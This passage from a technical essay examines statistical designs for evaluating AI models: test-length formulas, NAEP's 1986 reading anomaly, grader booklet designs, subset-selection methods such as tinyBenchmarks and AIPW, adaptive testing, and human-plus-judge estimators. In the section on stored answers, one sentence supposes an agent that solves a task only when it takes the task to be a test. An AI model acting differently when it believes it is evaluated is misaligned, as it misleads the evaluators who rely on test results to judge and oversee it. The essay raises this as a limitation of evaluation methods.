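An item is most informative about pupils whose ability is near its difficulty, and its information falls off on either side in roughly a bell curve with variance 1/a². Jewsbury averages this over the abilities of the population and the difficulties in the pool, both assumed normal, and the three variances simply add up:

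I ≈ 1.7a / √(2πV) × exp(−Δ² / 2V), with V = σ² + σ_d² + 1/a²

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the difficulties and Δ is the gap between average difficulty and average ability. When σ, σ_d and a are all 1 and Δ is 0, I is about 0.39. The table shows what it takes in this case to reach a standard error of 0.05, which is a twentieth of a standard deviation of ability.

| Items per test taker | Test takers needed | Total answers |
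|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,420 | about 1,420 |
| 5 | about 605 | about 3,020 |
| 10 | about 500 | about 5,020 |
| 100 | about 410 | about 41,000 |

Single-item tests need the fewest answers but the most people, so the best test length depends on the cost of recruiting each person. If recruiting one test taker costs as much as collecting c answers, the cheapest length is √(c/I) items. For c = 40, that is about ten items. Jewsbury notes that the long booklets of the older surveys made sense when getting into a school was the main expense.

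An item pool poorly matched to the test takers' ability reduces precision most when tests are short. If the items are on average one unit too hard, the error grows because each answer is less informative and because estimates of the average become harder to separate from estimates of the spread. Jewsbury's correction for both effects nearly doubles the number of test takers needed when each answers one item, but adds about 11% when each answers ten.

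Jewsbury tested the theory on NAEP's 2005 eighth-grade mathematics results, using 143 items and the 9,542 pupils who had answered at least 30 of them. Jewsbury repeatedly drew 250, 500 or 1,000 pupils, kept between one and 30 of each pupil's answers, and compared the estimated average with the average from the complete data. With six groups of pupils and 1,500 repetitions of every combination, this produced 189,000 estimates. The average error never exceeded 0.010 in any combination, even with one answer per pupil. It took about nine answers from each of 250 pupils to match the precision of one answer from each of 1,000. Standard errors were 6% to 12% larger for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils, because the items were less well matched to those groups' average ability.

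The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the complete-data average came from the same kind of model as the estimates. Both assume that ability follows a normal distribution, and with one answer per pupil the estimates depend almost entirely on that assumption. Jewsbury left skewed populations to future work. Single-item tests also depend on knowing each item's difficulty in advance. With 1,000 pupils and 143 items, each item gets about seven answers, too few to detect that an item has become easier. The difficulties came from pupils working through long booklets, so they may be wrong for an item given on its own.

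### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP found out in 1986 how much the rest of a booklet can affect scores. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes an apparent, substantial drop in reading scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, called the figures "unbelievable" in an interview for *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988). He argued that everyone would have noticed such a large fall, yet state officials and test publishers had seen nothing like it, and NAEP's other subjects looked normal. NAEP delayed its report, published it without comparisons to earlier years, and left the 1986 scores out of its next trend report as well.

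*The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists changes made since 1984, including a new definition of the age groups, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the year, and four subject areas in one survey. The Education Department appointed a panel to investigate the decline in reading scores, and *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports its findings. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had widened, and the panel thought the changes might have hurt weaker pupils most. It also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She thought the decline was real and pointed to the move away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel,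 replied that curricula don't change that fast.

Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but NAEP had changed so many things at once that they could not estimate the effect of the changes from the existing data. NAEP therefore ran a bridge study in 1988 that gave the 1984 and 1986 tests to similar groups of pupils. If one group did worse, the cause would be the test rather than the pupils.

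*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the results. According to the summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and was back at its 1984 level in 1988. The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". The bridge study traced the fall to the test but did not isolate a single cause, and the report described these results as "not fully understood".

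NAEP took the advice, and its *Context Effects* (2008) explains that questions used to measure change now appear in identical forms with identical timing. NAEP treats a question's estimated difficulty as valid only for the block and conditions that produced it. When it has to change a test, it prefers to give the old and new versions to random samples of the same population and match the results, rather than assume that shared questions have kept their difficulty. In 2004, for instance, about 24,100 pupils took a revised reading test and about 14,000 took the old one.

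In the anomaly, the fixed-response assumption failed because pupils' answers depended on what else was in the booklet and how the test was run, although the pupils weren't trying to mislead anyone. Evaluators can remove part of this problem by giving an AI model each prompt in a fresh conversation. That doesn't help with an agent that keeps notes between tasks, or with human graders, who remember the last answer they read. The problem also returns when evaluators change the scaffold, the time limit and the scoring between two model releases. Running the older model under both set-ups would serve as a bridge study and require one extra evaluation.

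### What carries over to AI systems

NAEP can give each pupil a short booklet because it tests thousands of pupils, drawn at random from the population it describes. An AI evaluator usually has a handful of systems, which are not a random sample. The average ability of five models from five companies is rarely of interest, and five is far too few for differences between booklets to average out. If each model got a different booklet, a model that got a hard one would seem weaker than it is.

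*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) points to two further differences. Language models never tire, so the main reason for short booklets doesn't apply to them. And a developer who tunes a single model for a special task has a sample of one, whereas psychometric models need many test takers. For a single system, Jewsbury's formula loses both the term for differences between test takers and the averaging over n. With I at 0.39, it takes about 1,020 items to measure one system's ability to within a standard error of 0.05. The evaluator can give one model all of these items, which no school could do with a child, but can't reach the same precision with fewer.

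Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fitted a two-parameter model to stored results from 2,211 language models on six benchmarks. The established package they compared with their own software, mirt, failed to produce a solution on four of the six. They attribute such failures partly to items that nearly every language model answers the same way. A fitted model can describe the items, and evaluators use it to pick the next item adaptively or to predict missing results. But the 2,211 language models are the ones people happened to submit to a public leaderboard. Their average would change if someone uploaded fifty variants of one model, so it doesn't estimate anything about AI systems in general.

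The booklet plan works for anything that the evaluator can assign to blocks of items, not only a population of test takers. Human graders are the closest match to pupils, since they are slow and expensive, can tire, and differ in severity. Prompt templates, agent scaffolds, or batches of repeated runs on different days can also take the place of booklets, with each one applied to three of seven task blocks. In each case the evaluator fills 21 of the 49 cells in the table and can still compare every pair of rows on a shared block.

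Generalising beyond the rows in the table requires random sampling. An evaluator can recruit graders at random from a professional register or draw templates at random from a long list, and repeated runs are already random draws if the evaluator doesn't choose the seeds. Scaffolds, like models, are few and built for particular purposes, so a result for seven scaffolds applies only to those seven.

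### Seven graders and seven blocks of prompts

Suppose an evaluator has a model's answers to 350 prompts and seven experts to grade them as pass or fail. If every expert graded every answer, the evaluator would need 2,450 grades. The evaluator divides the prompts at random into seven blocks of 50 and assigns the experts at random to the seven booklets in the table above. Each expert grades the three blocks in their booklet in the order shown. That is 150 answers per expert and three grades per answer, or 1,050 grades in total. If one grade takes an hour, as the comparisons in *GDPval* did, this design saves 1,400 hours of expert time.

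Any two booklets in the table share exactly one block, so any two graders have 50 prompts in common. The evaluator can use this overlap to check how well each pair agrees and to measure how strict each grader is. Suppose one grader fails 12 percentage points more answers than the average of the seven, and the other six each fail 2 points fewer than that average. For every prompt the strict grader saw, the evaluator subtracts the average of the three verdicts from that grader's verdict. These differences will average about 9.3 points, which is too small because the strict grader's own verdict is part of the average. In this design, multiplying by 9/7 corrects the figure exactly, giving 12.

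The evaluator can then adjust the grades. Without adjustment, the failure rate would be 2.7 points too high on the three blocks that the strict grader saw and 2 points too low on the other four. Over all 350 prompts these errors cancel, because each grader contributes equally. If each expert had graded only one block, the strict grader's block would have looked 14 points worse than the others, and no one could tell from the grades whether the grader was strict or the answers were bad. The blocks are also ordered so that each gets one grade from a first session, one from a second and one from a third. If graders become more lenient as they tire, the drift therefore affects all seven blocks equally.

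Comparisons between two graders also use data beyond the prompts they share. Suppose a single grade has a standard deviation of 30 points after allowing for the prompt and the grader's severity. Comparing two graders on only their 50 shared prompts gives a standard error of 6.0 points. Using the complete table, which also links them through the other five graders, lowers it to 3.9. Both figures assume that a strict grader is equally strict on every prompt. If an expert is harsh only about legal citations, the average severity will hide this, and 50 shared prompts may be too few to reveal it.

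All seven experts could instead have graded the same 150 prompts, for the same total of 1,050 grades. That would compare the graders slightly better, with a standard error of 3.5 points, but would leave out 200 prompts. If the true failure rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 35 points, the estimate of the model's average on new prompts of the same kind, graded by the same seven experts, would have a standard error of 3.0 points with 150 prompts and 2.1 with 350.

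If the evaluator wants to know how experts in general would grade the model, the seven graders are a sample, and Jewsbury's lower limit applies to them. Their severities have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which leaves a standard error of 5.3/√7, or 2.0 points, however many prompts they grade. Fourteen graders in two copies of the design, with blocks of 25 prompts, would produce the same 1,050 grades and reduce that part of the error to 1.4 points, but graders in different copies would share no prompts.

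## Experiments that replay stored benchmark results

Statisticians can calculate the likely error of a random sample before drawing it. Many AI evaluators instead choose items based on which ones earlier models got right or wrong. No formula gives the error of this method for an untested model, so researchers measure it with replay experiments.

A replay experiment starts from a complete table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each item. The researcher sets some models aside as targets and hides their results on all but a few items. A method can use the full rows of the other models, called source models, to choose those items and to learn how results on them relate to the full score. The method then estimates each target's full score, and the researcher compares the estimate with the actual score. Since no model has to be run, the researcher can repeat this hundreds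 of times with different splits.

### How a replay can flatter a method

The worst mistake is to choose items using the same models on which the method is later tested. Suppose five models each answer half of a large benchmark correctly, independently of one another. A random sample of 50 questions misses a given model's true score by 5.6 points on average. But about 38 out of 10,000 such samples will, by luck, be within 2 points for all five models. A researcher who searched for one of these samples and tested it on the same five models would report an error of 2 points or less. The sample's expected error on a sixth such model would still be 5.6 points.

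Ndzomga avoids this in the agent experiments with nested cross-validation, choosing the tasks afresh for every test using only the results of agents outside the test group. This removes the leak, but the test group can still contain models closely related to those outside it. If a leaderboard contains ten fine-tuned variants of one model, a random split will usually put some on each side, so the method predicts the results of some variants from those of others.

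Two other advantages are harder to remove. First, the sampled items are part of the full benchmark, so a subset with half the items agrees with the full score partly because that score includes the same items. Second, if the table stores one run per task, the same lucky or unlucky run counts in both the subset and the total. An evaluator who ran the subset again would get somewhat different outcomes, and the replay leaves out that error.

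### A hundred questions in place of 14,000

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea in *tinyBenchmarks*. They chose 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU and used them to estimate the scores of newly released models, with an average error just under 2 points. For a model that gets 65% right, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by about 3.8 points on average. Random sampling would therefore need about 400 questions to match the accuracy they got by choosing the questions and modelling the results.

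One of their methods lists, for each question, which past models answered it correctly. If two questions have the same list, there is little reason to run both, so a clustering algorithm sorts the questions into 100 groups with similar lists. The evaluator then runs one anchor point per group, which is the question nearest the group's centre. The estimate is the average of the anchor point results, weighted by group size.

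A second method replaces the list with the item's parameters in an item response model, which shortens each description to at most 16 numbers. The fitted model can also be used to estimate the new model's abilities from its 100 answers, and then to calculate its probability of success on each of the other 13,900 questions. In the simplest version, the observed answers make up 0.7% of the final estimate and these predictions make up the other 99.3%. A refined version averages this estimate with the weighted score on the anchors.

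This is purposive selection in Neyman's sense, like Gini and Galvani's choice of Italian districts. The 100 questions match the pool on past models' results, and every other question has an inclusion probability of zero. The estimate is good only if new models succeed and fail in the same patterns as old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that these patterns can shift over time, and that clustering can be unreliable for a model specialised in one domain. The new models in their MMLU test all came out within three weeks of each other, so the test shows little about how long the 100 questions stay representative.

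### Random items and a regression

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested whether such methods work because they choose items carefully. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models, and allowed 50 items per target model.

The simplest new method draws the 50 items at random. It then fits a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict a source model's full score from its results on those 50 items. The table gives the average error in percentage points for this method and several others. In the "similar models" column, the source models are a random three-quarters of the models and the targets are the rest. In the "stronger models" column, the source models are the weaker half and the targets are the top 30%.

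| Method, with 50 items | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points with item response model | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, predictions with correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, the regression reduced the error by 37% on average, while searching through 10,000 samples for the best items added very little. Anchor points with a plain weighted average did no better than random items. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found something similar on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaged over six subset sizes from 2% to 50% of the items, the error was 5.01 points for anchor points and 3.88 for plain random sampling. It was lower for the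 tinyBenchmarks method, at 3.25, and for the paper's own method, BestRand, at 2.87.

On stronger models, the regression had about three times the error of a plain average, and adding items hardly helped. With 200 items its error was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's had fallen to 2.0. Error that does not shrink as the sample grows is bias. It arises here because the regression learned its weights from weak models, and its penalty pulls estimates towards those models' average score.

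This test is severe because it leaves a gap between the best source model and the worst target, whereas a developer testing a new release usually has full results for the previous one. The regression's error would probably be smaller than 13.6 points in routine use. But the error is still a problem because it arises for models better than those already measured, which are the ones evaluators most want to know about. Even the tinyBenchmarks approach, which did much better than the regression, lost all of its advantage over random sampling.

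### A correction that survives bad predictions

The last row of the table is the method that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Its name is augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), where the propensity is what survey statisticians call the inclusion probability. For each target model, it uses the tested items to learn how the source models' results on an item predict the target's result on the same item. It then predicts the target's result on every item in the pool and calculates

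estimate = sample average + (average prediction over the pool − average prediction over the sample)

This is the two-phase estimator from survey theory, with predictions from other models in place of a cheap grader. Suppose a model passes 60% of its 50 items, and the predictions average 52% on those items and 55% over the whole pool. The sample was apparently 3 points harder than the pool, so the estimate is 63%. The predictions are 8 points too low on the sample, but this error cancels out if they are equally low across the rest of the pool, as they might be for an unusually strong model.

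The benefit depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with the target's results across items. In a large pool, the correction can reduce the variance by at most the square of this correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 can reduce the error by at most about 29%, and one of 0.5 by about 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured error reductions of 30.4% on similar models and 12.6% on stronger ones. On the stronger models, the correction still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, although the gain fell to 2.3% with 200 items.

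They also measured how similar each target was to its source models, by how much more often the two agreed on items than their accuracies would produce by chance. For two models that are both right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 68%. If they agree on 84% of items, the similarity is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%. Nearly every method, including AIPW, had larger errors on less similar models. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 items was more accurate overall than a plain average of 100 random items, but less accurate on the least similar models.

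The paper concludes that no method beats random sampling with twice as many items, even when the models are similar. Its averages don't quite support that. The plain average over 100 random items was off by 3.3 points, while a regression using only 50 random items was off by 2.9. The plain average over 200 random items was about as accurate as methods using 100 chosen or modelled ones. Still, doubling the sample requires no stored results and doesn't go wrong when models improve, so it is a reasonable choice wherever items are cheap to run.

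### Two replies

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, accept the regression but argue that the choice of items does matter. They choose items using a standard machine-learning rule for selecting variables. The rule starts with the item whose results are most informative about the source models' full scores, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy, where redundancy is how much the item's results overlap with those of items already chosen. To predict scores, they use a kernel regression that also accounts for pairs of items, since passing two particular items may indicate more than passing each of them separately.

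With 30 source models and 5% of the items, this method gave smaller errors and better rankings than random items with a regression, and it also beat the search through 10,000 samples. It performed poorly with very few source models. But adding the same kernel regression to ordinary anchor points gave comparable results, so much of the improvement seems to come from the prediction step. This finding is closer to Zhang and colleagues' argument than the dispute suggests. The method also has no correction like AIPW's, so its accuracy depends on the new model following the same patterns as the source models.

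*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) instead improves the predictions while keeping the correction. It treats the table of models and prompts as a matrix with missing entries and fills these in by assuming that a few underlying traits explain most of the results. A new model might resemble one older model on mathematics and another on creative writing, and matrix completion can detect both resemblances from a few scores.

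The method requires the new model's prompts to be chosen at random. It divides them into groups and predicts each group's scores from a completion that leaves those scores out, because predictions fitted to the same scores they are compared with would look too accurate. It then applies essentially the same correction as AIPW. It also scales the predictions down when they agree poorly with the observed scores, so that in large samples the variance is never higher than that of the plain average.

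On five text-generation benchmarks, this narrowed confidence intervals by up to 30%, about as much as doubling the number of prompts would. The gain would be smaller for a model unlike its predecessors, but the estimate would still be unbiased because the sample is drawn at random.

### Choosing the next item from the last answer

The methods so far give every model the same items, or draw them without regard to how the model is doing. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use an adaptive design modelled on computerised school tests. They first fit a two-parameter item response model to the stored results of 102 language models, separately for each benchmark. They then test a new model as follows:

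1. Start with a provisional estimate of the model's ability.
2. For every unused item, calculate the information a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability that a model of this ability answers it correctly.
3. Run the item with the most information.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, and report the final ability.

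On the scale used in these experiments, an item with discrimination a = 1 has an information value of 0.25 if its difficulty equals the model's ability, and 0.018 if its difficulty is four units higher. A weak model therefore gets easy items and a strong one gets hard items. Items with low discrimination rarely come up, which is useful because many of them had wrong answer keys.

Hofmann and colleagues replayed the training of six language models, using 61 to 94 saved checkpoints of each. They tested how well a checkpoint's result on one benchmark predicts its rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. For example, they used results on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, to predict rank on MMLU. Using a different benchmark avoids the built-in agreement between a subset and the benchmark it came from.

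With ten items, the adaptive test's predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for anchor points. With 50 items, the errors were 8.8 and 15.2. Compared with tinyBenchmarks, which uses 100 items, the adaptive test was only about one place more accurate (8.7 against 9.8), but its scores varied far less from one checkpoint to the next. On MMLU, it also beat random sampling on both measures with a fiftieth of the items. The adaptive test therefore improves rank accuracy most when an evaluator following a training run can use only a few items per checkpoint.

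The procedure estimates a model's ability on the item response scale, not its average score over the pool. Because two models may answer entirely different items, comparing them depends on the fitted difficulties being right for both. If a new model does well on a type of question with high fitted difficulty, its estimate can be wrong, and there is no random sample to reveal the error.

### Preserving an order and estimating a score

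A benchmark subset can rank agents very well but estimate their scores poorly. Suppose three agents have true scores of 40, 50 and 60, and a subset gives estimates of 55, 62 and 71. The order is correct, so the rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is at least 11 points too high. R², a common measure of prediction accuracy, is −1.45 here, compared with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a method that gives every agent the group's average score.

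Agent benchmarks often produce this pattern, because changing the scaffold can shift every agent's score while leaving the agents' ranking largely intact. Ndzomga replayed stored results from eight agent benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The filter that keeps tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70% removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. As in adaptive testing, the filter favors tasks of middling difficulty because P(1 − P) peaks at a pass rate of 50%.

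With the best selection rule in each test, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. R² was 0.90 when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, 0.65 when the held-out agents used a scaffold absent from the source data, and 0.54 when a random fifth of the agents were held out. The drop to 0.54 may be partly noise, since a fifth of the agents on the smallest benchmark is about three agents. But on Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, R² was negative for new scaffolds while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90, much as in the three-agent example.

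The most realistic test was to predict each agent's performance from agents submitted earlier, as on a live leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.90. The filter still needs updating as agents improve, because nearly all of this year's agents may solve a task that half of last year's solved. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark at the start, to check for drift, and after major jumps in capability. The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results.

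A random sample of tasks can also preserve the ranking of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) drew 15 random tasks from each of nine agent benchmarks and ranked the models by their average across the nine. Across 500 draws, this ranking had a mean correlation of 0.932 with the ranking from all the tasks, at an estimated saving of 82%. With 30 tasks per benchmark, the correlation rose to 0.976.

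The filter was more reliable than random selection of the same size when Ndzomga ranked agents within a single benchmark. Hardy and colleagues' results don't show that random tasks do as well, because they average over nine benchmarks, which partly evens out chance differences between samples. Some of the agreement they report is also inevitable, since a sample of 30 tasks includes nearly all of the smallest benchmark, which has only 33. Both studies rely heavily on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, so they are not independent evidence.

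Hardy and colleagues also examined whether the full ranking deserves to be reproduced. They estimate reliability, the share of the variation in measured results that reflects lasting differences between models:

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_T/n + V_S/k + V_E/(nk))

V_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V_T measures how much the models' relative performance changes with the task, V_S measures how much it changes with the scaffold, and V_E is the remaining noise. With n tasks and k scaffolds, adding tasks shrinks the V_T and V_E terms in the denominator but does not change V_S/k.

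On Online Mind2Web, the estimated reliability of the model ranking was 0.148, and adding unlimited similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. On the other benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged up to 0.841. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A small subset of tasks can therefore accurately reproduce a ranking that is reliable for choosing between complete systems but nearly useless for comparing the models they use.

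Scores were estimated less accurately than rankings on every benchmark. An evaluator choosing the best of five agents can tolerate this, but one deciding whether a model has passed a fixed capability threshold cannot, because that decision depends on the score.

### Spreading a fixed budget

For model rankings across different kinds of task, Hardy and colleagues found that breadth improved reliability more than depth. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested the value of breadth more directly, using three designs with exactly the same budget.

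Their stored results record whether eight language models endorsed each of 200 stereotypes about social groups. The prompts varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the perspective and the emotional tone. They used 18 such conditions with 20 templates each for the sampling test, giving 72,000 combinations of template and statement per model. They computed the reference score from the full table, then drew 200 responses per model with each design, repeating the draws 10,000 times.

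| Design, 200 responses per model | Mean error (points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| 200 combinations at random from the whole table | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| All 18 conditions, 11 or 12 statements in each | 1.75 | 5.5% |

The first design applies one carefully written prompt to every statement, as many bias tests do. This is an extreme form of cluster sampling, with a single cluster. By the design-effect formula, its 200 responses gave only as much information as about six responses spread at random.

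Stratifying by condition improved the scores slightly and made the rankings slightly worse. A random draw already puts about 11 responses in each condition, so stratifying had little imbalance to remove. The stratified design also used only one template per condition, or 18 templates, while 200 random combinations include about 154 different templates. Clustering within conditions probably offset the small gain from balancing them. Stratifying by condition and drawing a new template for each statement might have worked better than either design.

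The reference score is an average over prompts that Gan and colleagues chose, with equal weight on each condition. They did not draw the conditions from records of real use. An error of 1.75 points therefore measures how closely an estimate from 200 responses matches the average in this table, and the estimate could be further from the models' behaviour with actual users.

### Stored answers cannot react

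The fixed-response assumption always holds in a replay, because the outcomes were recorded before the researcher chose any items and the choice cannot change them. If the agent in the four-task example solves D only when it takes D to be a test, the stored table records D as solved. A replay would then show no error for any subset, although every estimate would overstate the agent's performance in real use.

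The same limitation affects comparisons between methods. Maia Polo and colleagues published their 100-question versions so that others could use them. If a developer tunes a model to those 100 questions, the clustering will still give each one the weight of its whole group. A fresh random draw from 14,000 questions is harder to tune for. A replay scores both the public list and the fresh draw using answers collected before anyone chose the questions, so it can only compare how well each represents the pool.

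## Experiments on dividing human labels and repeated runs

The replay experiments tested ways to spend less on running models. When experts have to grade the answers, grading often costs more than running the model. Results from earlier models are also less useful, because nobody has graded those models' answers to a new set of prompts. The evaluator has to choose which answers to grade using cheap signals, such as another model's ratings.

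### Active testing and its weights

Kossen and colleagues introduced active testing in 2021. The evaluator runs a cheaper model, called the surrogate, on the whole pool to predict which items the system under test is likely to fail. The evaluator then draws those items with higher probability and corrects for this by weighting each result by roughly the inverse of the item's probability of being drawn, much as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

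This works well only if the surrogate correctly identifies where the system is reliable. Suppose the surrogate is confident about 500 of 1,000 answers and unsure about the rest, and the evaluator can pay for 100 grades. The table shows the standard error of the estimated failure rate, in percentage points, for four ways of allocating those grades. The true failure rates in the confident and unsure halves are 1% and 30% in the first case, where the surrogate is accurate, and 20% and 30% in the second, where it is not.

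| Grades in confident half / unsure half | Good guide | Bad guide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 50 / 50 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 38 / 62 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 10 / 90 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

With the 10/90 split, each failure found in the confident half counts as 50 answers and moves the estimate by five points. This hardly matters if such failures are rare, but it makes the estimate unreliable if they are common. The 38/62 split gets most of the benefit with almost no risk.

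Liu and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted active testing to models that write free text. An earlier version for classification tasks measured the surrogate's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to its first word. Liu and colleagues averaged this measure over whole answers, but the average mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. With 100 labels, the adapted method did no better than uniform random sampling on any of four benchmarks. A measure based on meaning didn't fix this, so they attribute the failure to the weights. The surrogate was often confident about questions on which the larger model was unsure, and the few such questions in the sample dominated the estimate. Because Liu and colleagues built both adaptations themselves, the result provides little evidence about active testing on the classification tasks it was designed for.

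### Strata from a smaller model's disagreement

Their own method uses the surrogate more cautiously:

1. Have the surrogate answer every question in the pool ten times, and group the answers that mean the same thing. If seven answers agree on one meaning and three on another, the semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the meanings are, is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. The self-consistency, or share of the most common answer, is 0.7.
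2. Put all questions with zero entropy into one stratum. Sort the rest by entropy into four strata of equal size.
3. Give each stratum a number of labels proportional to Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75), where Nₕ is its size and pₕ is its average self-consistency. The square root takes the place of the unknown standard deviation in Neyman allocation.
4. Draw questions at random within each stratum, grade the larger model's answers to them, and calculate the usual stratified estimate.

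As with any stratified sample, a poor choice of strata costs precision but causes no bias.

The constant 0.75 has a large effect. Suppose the surrogate gives the same answer all ten times on 400 of 1,000 questions. In that stratum pₕ is 1 and the square root is zero, so without the constant the stratum would get only the minimum of one label. If the larger model failed that one question, the estimated failure rate would rise by 40 percentage points. With the constant, the stratum gets about 30 of the 100 labels, compared with 40 under proportional allocation.

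Because the square root never exceeds 0.5, no stratum's sampling rate can be more than five-thirds of another's, apart from rounding. The 38/62 split above has that ratio. The stratified estimator also weights by inverse probability, but its weights can't differ much. Liu and colleagues attribute their improvement to the change of estimator, but the narrow range of weights probably contributed as much.

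The experiments used 3,000 simulated draws for each setting. With 70 labels, the method's mean squared error was up to 28% lower than uniform sampling's. The table shows how many labels each approach needed to reach the same precision. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMBench tests models that read images.

| Benchmark | Pool | Labels, uniform sampling | Labels, stratified method | Saving |
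|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 4,329 | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%, but it depends on the surrogate. The MMLU-Redux figure comes from a surrogate with 4 billion parameters. With a 2-billion-parameter surrogate, the mean squared error on the same benchmark fell by about 16% on average, equivalent to saving about 16% of the labels. Proportional allocation over the same strata reduced the error by about 9%.

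Small differences between variants mean little in these simulations. With 100 labels, the method's relative error was five points lower than that of an allocation using the true standard deviations, even though that allocation should be about the best possible.

Liu and colleagues chose these four benchmarks because a program can check the answers, so grading noise would not affect the comparison. The method has not yet been shown to work on open-ended answers, where experts are most needed and grouping by meaning is harder.

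### Combining an automatic judge with a human sample

A language model can also grade every answer itself, with a random human sample to correct it. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this into a general framework in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. It belongs to the same family as the two-phase estimator from survey theory. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, write it in a form that, for a single stratum, becomes

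estimate = ȳ(sample) + b × (s̄(pool) − s̄(sample))

Here ȳ is the average human grade, s̄ is the average judge score, and b sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. The estimate ignores the judge when b = 0 and becomes the difference estimator when b = 1.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 answers. Human experts grade a random 100 of them and pass 62, while the judge passes 77 of the same 100. The difference estimator adds the 3-point gap between the judge's two pass rates to the human pass rate, which gives 62 + 3 = 65%. Setting b to 0.5 halves that adjustment and gives 63.5%.

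As in two-phase sampling, the judge's leniency causes no bias, because the experts grade a random sample. Grading only the answers that the judge flagged would bias the estimate.

The best value of b is the slope of a regression of human grades on judge scores. An evaluator who estimates b from the same human grades uses them twice, which can add some bias and, when there are few grades, a lot of noise.

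Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human grades a judge can replace. Suppose n* human grades alone would give the desired precision. Solving Kim's variance formula for the number n still needed when the judge also grades N answers gives

1/n = 1/N + (1/n* − 1/N) / (1 − R²)

where R² is the squared correlation between human grades and the predictions made from the judge's. With a target of 200 and R² = 0.7, a judge that grades 2,000 answers cuts the human grades to 65. Grading still more answers automatically helps little, because n can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. With a weak judge the benefit almost disappears. For a target of 100 and R² = 0.1, the evaluator needs 95 human grades if the judge grades 200 answers and 92 if it grades 400.

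An R² of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.84, which few judges will reach on every kind of answer. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the answers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The evaluator can therefore send more human grades to the kinds of answer that the judge handles badly. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for 500 answers and 0.3 for another 500. To match 200 human grades, the evaluator needs 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. A single sampling rate for both groups would need about 102. The saving reaches 12.9% when the two values are 0.8 and 0.1, but is just over 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. Kim calculated these savings from the variance formula, assuming that the evaluator already knows each R². A mistaken split can add far more grades than a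 good one saves. Taking 150 grades from the first group and 45 from the second also reaches the target, but uses more than twice as many grades as the best split.

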